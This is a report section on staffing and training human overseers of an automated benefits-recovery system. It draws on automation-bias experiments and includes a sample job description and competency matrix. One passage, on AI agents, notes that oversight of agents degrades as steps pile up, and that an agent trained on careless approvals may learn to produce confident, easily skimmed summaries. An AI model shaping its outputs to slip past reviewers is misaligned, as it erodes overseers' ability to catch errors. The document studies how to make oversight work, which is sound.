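Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes a person more likely to understand the situation, stay in control and use the available powers well, rather than as one of the four conditions. An overseer could therefore pass every competence review and still protect nobody, for example because the letters go out before the cancel button takes effect.

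The authors group the factors that help or hinder oversight into the technical design of the system, the individual and the working environment. A deployer can use a similar division to see how far a job description will take it:

| Condition | What a job description can secure | What system design must provide | What management must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Written authority to cancel a demand or stop the system | A cancel function that works before the letter goes out | Acceptance of the overseer's decision |
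| Access to information | Required knowledge of benefit rules, and a right to see the whole file | Payslips and tax records beside the calculation | Training and enough time per case |
| Control over one's own actions | Limits on hours of continuous review | A pace the overseer can follow | Sufficient staff, breaks and varied work |
| Fitting intentions | A clear purpose, with no conflicting duties | No extra obstacles to overriding | No volume targets and no penalties for justified overrides |

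The job description helps most with the first two conditions. It can require overseers to take the time they need, but at the invented agency that requirement would not increase their time from 3.6 minutes to 12.

Sterz and colleagues expect that people who have to justify their conduct may pay closer attention, but may also avoid an override if it means filing a report, as the Polish advisers had to do. The agency could ask for a short reason for every demand the overseer accepts or rejects, so that agreeing is not the easier option.

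After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) propose a similar set of conditions in *The Oversight Fallacy*: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They observe that a pause button does not help people who cannot tell what the system has done or when to pause it. Neither set includes a threshold for deployers to apply. Sterz and colleagues say effectiveness is a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

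### When no person can do the job

Sometimes a task analysis should lead the deployer not to write the job description. The psychologist Bainbridge made the classic argument for this possibility in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

Citing earlier experiments, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Rare faults therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators who seldom step in also lose the skill to do so.

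Reading files is more active than watching a display, so the half-hour limit does not carry over directly to the benefits agency, but the rarity of errors still matters. An overseer who checks 30 demands a day at the current error rate sees three wrong ones every two days. If a better system made one error in 1,000 demands, the same overseer would see one about every 33 working days and would have little practice in recognising it.

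The other part concerns the monitor's ability to check the computer. A company automates a decision because the computer decides better than people do, then asks a person to check its decisions. If designers can fully specify the decision, the computer makes it faster than a person can, using more factors and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify it in real time. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgment was inadequate, it has no reason to prefer that judgment when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task."

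This argument is strongest where the person and the machine work from the same information. A loan officer who sees the same 300 variables as a credit-scoring program is unlikely to improve on its calculation. The benefits overseer is better placed, because a payslip that the software has not seen can prove a demand wrong. For each error on its list, the agency should therefore ask whether the overseer has evidence, or an understanding of the claimant's situation, that the system lacks.

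The problem is harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, such as searching records, writing to an employer and sending a demand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that checking the final output is not enough, but that plans and intermediate steps accumulate faster than anyone can review them. People who must approve one step after another stop reading what they approve. They also get less practice at the underlying work, so, in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". If developers train the agent on these careless approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

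One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. That difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. The evidence combines older research on automation with recent studies and users' own reports, and much of it comes from programming and essay writing. It therefore gives a benefits office reason for caution, but does not measure how fast its overseers' abilities would decline.

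They still want people to oversee agents, but with developers limiting what an agent may do without approval, and deployers scheduling breaks, rotating staff and having overseers regularly do the work without AI. They also propose planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. An agency that plants errors should at least tell its overseers, and keep those errors out of its figures on the system's real performance.

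The analysis should conclude that the job cannot be done if no available evidence would reveal a serious error, if the evidence arrives only after irreversible harm, if the overseer could not judge the evidence better than the system does, or if the work needs more hours than the deployer will pay for. At the invented agency, only the last condition holds for most errors. The job could be done by a team of 14 but not by 4.

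### Fewer cases, a better interface, a different system or none

Hiring ten more overseers would solve the agency's problem as long as the number of demands stays the same. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. He is mainly concerned with fields such as patent applications, where outsiders decide how much arrives. A benefits agency decides how many demands to issue, so it could limit the system to the 120 a day that four people can check, perhaps by dropping the smallest debts.

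*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends making such a limit automatic, so that the deployer must slow the system, pause low-priority work or add reviewers when the load on reviewers exceeds a set capacity. Automatic checks can also remove bad cases before anyone reads them. If a check like HMRC's removed 12 percent of the agency's demands, 352 would remain, and 12 overseers could handle them.

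Continuing to issue 400 demands while reviewing only some of them is riskier. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If a filter sends the overseers 120 demands that include only 15 of the 20 wrong ones, 5 wrong demands go out every day however skilled the overseers are. The EDPS adds that reviewers of samples usually find errors after the decision has taken effect, and that errors affecting particular groups may never enter the sample. It advises more frequent checks where risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

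A better interface can shorten each check. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether a debt case meets each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement. The same saving would cut the agency's time per check from 12 minutes to about 8.9 and the number of overseers it needs from 14 to 10. But the students were new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case. Some also accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, so the assistant's errors belong on the list too.

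A different system may need less checking even if it is hardly more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. With 400 demands a day, the first would require about 31 hours of checking and the second just under 24, and four overseers have 24 hours between them. The agency could not copy these shares, because the target was only 76 percent reliability, which is far too low for repayment demands. But it could test how much review each candidate needs before buying one. It could also follow Bainbridge's advice that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient.

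If none of this is enough, the agency should not use the system. The EDPS warns against relying on human oversight to justify deploying a defective algorithm. The drawbacks of even effective oversight can outweigh its benefits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it may undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own. Before hiring 14 people to check its software, the agency should find out how many overpayments they could identify without the software.

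## Which knowledge and training help overseers catch errors

The invented benefits agency wants its overseers to catch the 20 wrong repayment demands among the 400 its system produces each day. It could hire people who know benefit law, teach them how the software works, warn them about automation bias, or let them practise on the software's past mistakes. The experimental evidence is strongest for subject knowledge and practice on mistakes, and much weaker for general courses on AI and warnings about automation bias.

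In most of these experiments, participants solve cases with advice from a system, and the researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong. They then compare how often people with different backgrounds or training follow the wrong advice. The participants are physicians, programmers, tutors or students, and none are benefits officers. The agency can use the results to choose its requirements, but not to predict how many wrong demands its own overseers will catch.

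### Domain expertise

Someone who knows the subject well is more likely to notice that an output cannot be right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale for breast findings. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

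| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. When the suggestion was correct, the three experience groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told who would reject a wrong suggestion. The percentages do not apply to ordinary practice, because the researchers invented the AI product and made 30 percent of its later suggestions wrong.

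Later studies in other fields also found that expertise helps, though the size of the advantage varies. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of an online panel on the same tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong in 66.0 percent of cases and the panel members in 75.5 percent. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists in a breast-imaging simulation and found that the more advanced trainees were much less prone to automation bias. The sample was very small, and the trainees worked from written case descriptions instead of images.

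Programming is a closer parallel to the benefits agency, because people can find the evidence of an error if they look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and repaired the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 percent. The rate was 17 percent for beginners, 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced.

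These results support requiring the agency's overseers to know the benefit rules and be able to read a payslip. Familiarity with AI tools is a poor substitute for that knowledge and skill.

Expertise has limits, however. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports on a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90 percent to 60, then 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. When the AI's reliability was 0, they could be right only by rejecting its answer, and they often failed to do so. Only 6 of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

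Many physicians evidently rejected individual answers without concluding that the system was failing. Someone who reviews individual cases well may therefore still supervise the whole system poorly.

The trial also tested a popular remedy, cognitive forcing, by having one group form its own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve performance. In the final block, that group was right in 52 percent of cases, against 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Neely notes that the task involved a single skill, that 38 percent of the participants were still in training and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. One such trial does not prove that deciding first is harmful, but the agency should test the practice before it commits staff time to it.

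Experts may also spend their time badly. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks, which saves no work. They later proposed focusing on tests where they expected the AI to do worse, such as those with unique answers or with zero or full points, and on tests where too low a mark would make a student fail. To select cases this way, overseers need to know where the system is weak.

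### Knowledge of how the system works

The evidence favours knowledge of the particular system, such as knowing that it goes wrong for people with seasonal jobs, over a general grasp of the technology, such as knowing how a language model produces text.

Some early findings suggested that general knowledge protects people. In 2021 Jacobs and colleagues showed 220 clinicians treatment recommendations from a machine-learning system, some of them wrong, together with explanations. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports that clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". But the clinicians rated their own familiarity, and those who knew machine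 learning may have differed in other ways. Following a recommendation is also the right choice when it is good.

A later trial gives less reason to expect a course to produce this caution. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

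Physicians with unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

These results show that wrong advice can still have a large effect after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had taken the course, the results don't show that it was useless; untrained physicians might have done even worse. An agency that wants to know whether its own course works needs to compare people who have taken it with people who have not yet done so.

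General knowledge may also make people too sure of themselves. Researchers led by Aalto University found that ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance, and that users who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated it more (HIIT, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*). An overseer's confidence after a course is therefore weak evidence of competence. Dissanayake and colleagues found overconfidence in individual tasks too. In 79 percent of the cases where programmers missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

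Training on the weaknesses of a specific system has produced better results, though only on some tasks. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) presents a method that finds groups of cases in which people should or should not rely on a model and describes those groups in plain words. In an experiment with road images, people alone and the AI alone were each right about 79 percent of the time. People who used the AI without preparation were right 77.2 percent of the time, and an introduction based on the method raised accuracy by 5.4 percent. An alternative introduction brought no significant gain, so the improvement probably did not come just from getting used to the task.

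The method did not help with a set of general-knowledge questions. The AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people on these questions, so people had less to add, and they could already see its explanations. Training helps little if the overseer has no better basis for judgment than the system, as in Bainbridge's impossible task.

The agency could write its own rules from its list of errors. Overseers would learn what to check in the 12 minutes from a rule such as "Check the monthly payslips if the claimant does seasonal work", but not from a lecture on how software matches records.

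On-screen explanations can also show overseers how a system reached its output, but they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who saw wrong recommendations with simple explanations chose worse treatments than they did without advice. Later work suggests that the form of the explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosing radiology cases did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were 12.2 percent more accurate than physicians without the model and 7.2 percent more accurate than those who saw its standard answer. Part of this gain may have come from better advice, since the prompt that produced the steps also made the model's own answers 5 percentage points more accurate.

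Reasoning steps are useful if the overseer can check them against something. If a benefits system shows the income it used for each month, the overseer can compare those figures with the payslips, which isn't possible if the system shows only "income exceeded the limit".

### Knowledge of automation bias and general warnings

Several experiments suggest that telling overseers about automation bias and asking them to be sceptical can make them more suspicious without making them better at finding errors.

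Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommended answers, half of which were wrong. Before they started, 19 of the students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. The students who read the longer text accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8 percent of the correct answers, compared with 19.1 percent in the other group, and that difference was statistically significant.

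To illustrate why this matters for the agency, suppose that overseers handled a day's demands exactly as these students handled the puzzles, which is unlikely.

| | Wrong demands caught (of 20) | Correct demands rejected (of 380) |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 9 | 73 |
| Full text on ChatGPT's limits | 10 | 140 |

The agency would catch about one more wrong demand a day but cancel 67 more correct ones. General suspicion leads overseers to reject many correct outputs when most outputs are right, and the share that is right is much larger in a real office than in the experiment.

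Other studies support this conclusion. In two image-classification experiments, Peters and Scharlau gave participants AI advice whose quality declined over time. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their research centre, TRR 318, reports that calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, followed by a diagnostic case. After consulting a chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than did students whose accuracy was unchanged, so the students could sense its influence but apparently not whether it was good or bad. Because all the students attended the lecture, the study cannot show whether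 the lecture had any effect.

Puppart and Aru cite two studies in which short texts helped. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. Chiang and Yin's warning may have worked because it described a particular weakness. The result of the five-minute text is harder to reconcile with the Estonian one, but Puppart and Aru tested only 36 students and could have missed a modest benefit.

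Warnings about individual cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating for each recommendation, with the ratings supplied by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested all the cues together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

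The traffic light is a feature of the system rather than something the overseer knows. Overseers could also come to rely too much on the light itself if they stop checking whenever it is green. Still, the result suggests that knowing when to doubt an output helps people more than being told to doubt AI in general.

### Practice on the system's real failures

The clearest comparison between a warning and practice is an older laboratory experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this by opening displays of tank levels and gas flows.

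The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters gave feedback on detection after each 20-minute unit. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had also experienced failures in training. The second group had also looked up more information while the aid reported no problem.

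The benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. At the end of the test the aid reported a fault but named the wrong one, and 74 percent of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look more closely for faults the aid had failed to report.

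For the benefits agency, a missing alarm resembles an overpayment that the system never demands back, and a wrong diagnosis resembles a wrong demand. Overseers who practise only on wrong demands may not get better at finding missed overpayments, so practice has to include every type of error the agency expects overseers to catch.

Practice also has to teach people how to interpret what they find. One in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every display needed to disprove it. An officer can likewise open the payslips and miss that they contradict the demand, so a record that overseers opened the right documents would not be proof that they understood them.

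Only 23 students completed the experiment, and all were new to the task. Later work supports parts of the finding. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. The aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more than its good performance did. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants repaired 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing the results for their first three solutions. Feedback may explain the improvement, but so may greater familiarity with the tasks and the software.

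The programming study also suggests that the effect of seeing a failure may not last long. Participants who met a hidden defect in the task right after the agent's code had visibly failed caught 12 of 24 such defects. Those who completed one task with correct code in between caught only 1 of 11, though these 11 attempts came from just six people. Across all later tasks, a visible failure made no difference on average.

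Bahner's trainees, by contrast, stayed alert through nine correctly handled faults. This may be because they had practised on the same type of failure they later met and had received feedback on it, whereas the programmers had seen code fail its checks and then had to find defects that the checks missed. Neither experiment retested people weeks later, so the results do not show how often overseers need to practise.

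Practice can also make people more selective. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. It explained how language models fail and had pupils judge and improve prompts and answers. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt. In half the problems, the prompt left out important information. The workshop group accepted 51.5 percent of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the other group, while both groups accepted good prompts at similar rates. After using an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others.

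The Estonian students lacked this selective doubt after reading a text. The comparison is rough because the pupils did different tasks and the workshop lasted much longer. Clerc and colleagues also assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and they cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

### How far both findings can be true

Exposure to failures helps overseers catch errors, while warnings can do little. Bahner and colleagues observed both in one experiment, in which every student had been warned. Overseers learn from a warning that errors exist, but not what they look like or where to look for them. Someone who has missed an error and then learned about it knows both, at least for that type of error.

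Overseers can learn the same lesson on the job, but only after a mistake that harms someone. When the spacecraft aid missed another fault later in the test, only 22 percent of the students without failure training overlooked it, almost as few as in the trained group. At the agency, the equivalent of the earlier missed fault could be a demand sent to a family for money it does not owe.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey was also one of the researchers who found that exposure to failures helps. The two findings are consistent if "prevented" means "eliminated", because 18 percent of the students with failure training still overlooked the first fault the automation missed. The review gives good reason not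 to rely on training alone, but it does not justify abandoning it.

Some warnings are useful, and people don't always learn from encountering failures. The physicians in the heart-sound trial worked with an AI that grew steadily worse, and most did not report noticing. Whether overseers learn from a failure may depend on feedback. If an overseer approves a wrong demand and never hears about it, the system will seem to have been right.

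The agency could therefore replace a two-hour lecture with ten practice files at 12 minutes each. It would have to choose the files deliberately, because ten picked at random would have only a 40 percent chance of including at least one wrong demand. It might use one example of each of the four errors on its list, including a missed overpayment, and six cases that the system handled correctly. After each file, a trainer would tell the overseer the right answer and which document proved it. The six correct cases matter as much as the four errors, because without them the overseers might learn to reject everything.

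## Writing the job description

The experiments suggest that overseers do better when they know the subject and have practised on the system's own errors. According to the task analysis, a proper check at the agency takes 12 minutes. The job description turns such findings into requirements, each of which should be specific enough for an assessor who has never met the overseer to test. Two assessors are much less likely to disagree about whether someone can calculate a benefit from a set of payslips than about whether that person has "good knowledge of benefits", because they can mark the calculation.

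### A sample job description

The invented benefits agency could use the following text for overseers who check repayment demands one at a time. It assumes that the agency has solved its staffing problem, either by hiring 14 overseers or by issuing fewer demands.

> **Overseer of repayment demands**
>
> **Purpose.** You stop demands for money that claimants do not owe and demands that discriminate unlawfully, and you let correct demands through. **Powers.** You may change or cancel any demand. You may pause all demands if you suspect a fault that affects many people, and must do so if you find the same fault in five demands in one day. Only the head of decision quality may restart them. The head also settles disagreements between overseers, and the disputed demand does not go out until then. **Tasks.** You compare each demand with the claimant's payslips, letters and tax record, and give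 a one-sentence reason for accepting, changing or cancelling it. Each month you also check 20 cases in which the system made no demand. For these checks you use only software that the agency has tested. **Knowledge.** You can calculate a benefit from payslips under the current rules. You can explain what data the system uses, when it issues a demand, where it often fails, whom its errors affect most and what the last update changed. You reach sound decisions whether or not you can see the system's result. **Time.** You check at most 30 cases a day and do no other work while checking. A demand that no overseer has checked does not go out. **Reporting line.** You report to the head of decision quality, who is not responsible for the amount recovered. You may take any concern to the data protection officer. **Protection.** No single override or pause that you justified from the file counts against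 you in pay, promotion, discipline or contract renewal, even if it proves wrong. **Review.** The agency tests the abilities listed under "Knowledge" before you start, at least once a year and after each major update. You see your results and may contest them. If you fall short, you receive training and work with a second overseer until you pass.

An agency in a hurry could easily write something vaguer for each clause:

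| Clause | Weak wording | Reason for the wording in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Ensure responsible use of the system" | An assessor can count wrong demands but cannot observe "responsible use" |
| Powers | "May raise concerns about outputs" | Someone else would have to act on the concern before the letter goes out |
| Tasks | "Monitor the system's decisions" | Monitoring can leave no trace, whereas a colleague can check a written reason against the file |
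| Domain knowledge | "Good knowledge of benefits" | A calculation has a right answer |
| Technical knowledge | "Understands AI" | A general course would satisfy this, even if it never mentioned the agency's system |
| People and algorithms | "Is aware of automation bias" | People can know about the bias and still accept wrong outputs |
| Time | "Has sufficient time for each case" | A manager can call any amount of time sufficient |
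| Reporting line | "Reports to the operations manager" | A manager who has to recover money has a reason to discourage cancellations |
| Protection | "We value open feedback" | An overseer who loses a promotion after an override could not rely on this |
| Review | "We review performance regularly" | It gives no date, content or consequence |

### Purpose, powers and tasks

The purpose clause mentions correct demands because an overseer who only had to prevent wrong ones could do so by cancelling every demand. The clause can also state which error overseers should watch for more closely. The EDPS contrasts a bank that wrongly flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a clinic that misses a breast cancer, which may lead to a death. At the benefits agency, a wrong demand can take money from a family at once, whereas an officer can usually reissue a demand that a colleague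 wrongly cancelled. The agency might therefore instruct overseers to hold a doubtful demand until the claimant has sent documents.

The clause refers to unlawful discrimination, not to the supplier's measure of fairness. A supplier might promise that its software makes errors equally often for men and women. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, in a similar case about hiring, that overseers need not follow the provider's statistical measure but should consider EU non-discrimination law. That law is harder to apply than a formula because courts have relied more on context than on statistics. Overseers at the agency would need a lawyer to consult, and an assessor could not always mark their answers right or wrong.

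The EDPS checklist asks deployers to state in the task description that the operator may override the system. People who examine a system but cannot override it may achieve little. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

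The authority to stop the system needs a threshold as well as a general permission, because an overseer may hesitate to halt a whole agency's work on a suspicion. Suppose the 20 wrong demands a day divide evenly among the three types of fault on the agency's list, and the overseers catch them all. If the system were paused whenever one overseer found three demands with the same fault in a day, a team of 14 would stop it on about four days in ten by chance alone. With a threshold of five, that would happen less than once in 100 working days. A serious new fault would still trigger a pause quickly. If an update made 30 percent of demands wrong in the same way, each overseer would see about nine of them on the first day.

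DLA Piper advises deployers to decide who may pause the system and how quickly that person can do it. The agency should time the pause in a rehearsal, because a two-day delay would let 800 demands go out.

Overseers also need to know what happens when they disagree with each other. The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaking procedure, and extends it to disagreements between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence. The agency should be careful with the second use, because requiring a manager's approval for a cancellation whenever the software reports high confidence would give overseers the most work in the cases where a wrong output looks most convincing. In the sample, an overseer's cancellation takes effect without approval.

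The tasks clause restricts the use of software because overseers may now hand their reviews to AI. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several contractors who graded a chatbot's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An overseer who pastes a file into a chatbot and copies its opinion has added a second automated decision to the first. The sample allows some assistance, because a tool that finds the relevant page may save time, but the agency has to test the tool for errors first.

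### Technical operation for a non-engineer

A benefits officer who oversees an automated benefits system needs to know what goes into it, what its result means, where it fails, whom it fails most often and what has changed recently, but does not need to read computer code. The agency can put this information on two pages, using the supplier's documents and its own tests.

An overseer who knows that the system uses only reported incomes and yearly tax records also knows that payslips and letters could contain information it has not used.

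The system issues a demand when the two incomes differ by more than a fixed threshold. If the agency lowered the threshold from 200 euros to 100, more people would receive demands even though their behavior had not changed. Overseers who did not know about the change might think fraud had increased.

Other systems give each case a score. An overseer has to know whether a score of 90 means a 90 percent chance, a rank among all claimants or a number of points. Overseers can check stated confidence against past results. If only 80 of 100 demands with a stated confidence of 90 percent were correct, the score is too high. The EDPS recommends showing confidence scores, but they help only people who can interpret them. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges have used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the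 training to interpret its results and sometimes followed its recommendations without evaluating them critically.

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 40 of the agency's 400 daily demands go to seasonal workers:

| Group | Demands | Wrong demands | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 360 | 12 | 3.3% |
| Total | 400 | 20 | 5% |

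A demand sent to a seasonal worker is six times as likely to be wrong as one sent to someone else. The agency could allow 30 minutes for each seasonal worker's file and 10 minutes for every other file, which would again take 80 hours. But 12 of the 20 wrong demands go to other people, so overseers cannot skip those files, and the agency would have to test whether 10 minutes is enough to review each one.

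Updates can make this knowledge obsolete. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because training may no longer match the system's logic. For example, if an update let the agency's system read scanned letters, overseers would have to look for letters it had misread instead of searching the archive for every missing letter.

### How people and algorithms affect each other

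The sample requires the overseer to make sound decisions both with and without seeing the system's result, so that an assessor can compare the two. If an overseer calculates the right amount from the payslips alone but accepts a wrong amount when the system proposes it, the system has probably influenced the decision.

The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests without the system's support. The EDPS suggests that operators could record their own decision before they see the system's result, where time allows, to make automation bias easier to detect. The same practice did not improve decisions in the heart-sound trial, but the agency can use it to measure overseers on a few files without requiring it for all 400.

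People may also follow a system selectively. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their own professional intuition. An overseer who distrusts young claimants might accept wrong demands against them and check everyone else's carefully. Their total number of overrides would look normal, so an assessor has to compare decisions across groups of claimants.

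### Time, reporting line, protection and review

The limit of 30 cases a day follows from the staffing calculation. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that operators do nothing else during oversight. It also recommends compulsory recovery periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The limit must not become a target. On a day with many irregular incomes an overseer might finish only 20 cases, and the remaining demands would wait.

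The 20 monthly checks of cases without a demand count towards the same limit. They take each overseer about four hours a month, or about 56 hours for a team of 14. A team with just enough people for the daily demands would need some spare capacity or have to accept a small delay.

The reporting line matters because the person who assesses overseers also shows them, through praise or blame, what the job is in practice. If that manager has to recover a certain sum each month, each cancelled demand makes that target harder to meet. Moving the overseers to another manager removes this conflict only if the new manager's results do not depend on the same sum. Access to the data protection officer, who advises on and monitors compliance with data protection law, gives overseers someone else to turn to if their manager is the problem. Levitina suggests that this officer could also provide second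 opinions.

The protection clause covers justified overrides that turn out to be wrong. Without it, overseers would be protected only when they were certain, so they would approve doubtful demands. But the clause covers only single decisions, so the agency can still act on a pattern. If someone repeatedly cancels correct demands in a competence review, the agency can require more training. Otherwise the clause would protect an overseer who cannot do the work.

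A job description may also be a weak legal basis for such a promise, depending on the country and the type of contract. Most overseers have no special legal protection, so the agency could repeat the clause in the employment contract or in an agreement with the staff union.

The review clause states when the test takes place and what follows from a poor result, so that candidates know both before they accept the post. It refers to "these abilities", which ties the test to the job. An assessor who wanted to add a question on how neural networks learn would first have to show which part of the work requires the answer.

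### The competency matrix

The job description sets one level of competence for everyone in the post. A competency matrix adds the levels below and above it, so the agency can see what a new overseer still has to learn. The EDPS recommends an up-to-date matrix for each function that deals with critical systems, and describes the matrix as the features an organisation looks for in candidates. The agency can use the same matrix for recruitment and later reviews.

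| Ability | Trainee, with a second overseer | Independent overseer | Lead overseer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating benefits | Handles a steady monthly income | Handles irregular income and changed circumstances | Resolves cases that the guidance does not cover | Marked calculations from closed files |
| Telling wrong demands from correct ones | Finds common errors with a checklist | Finds every type of error on the agency's list and accepts correct demands | Recognises new types of error and adds them to the list | Detection rate and false override rate on seeded cases |
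| Explaining the system | Names its inputs | Explains the threshold, known failures, error rates by group and last update | Judges whether an update requires new training | Oral questions about a real demand |
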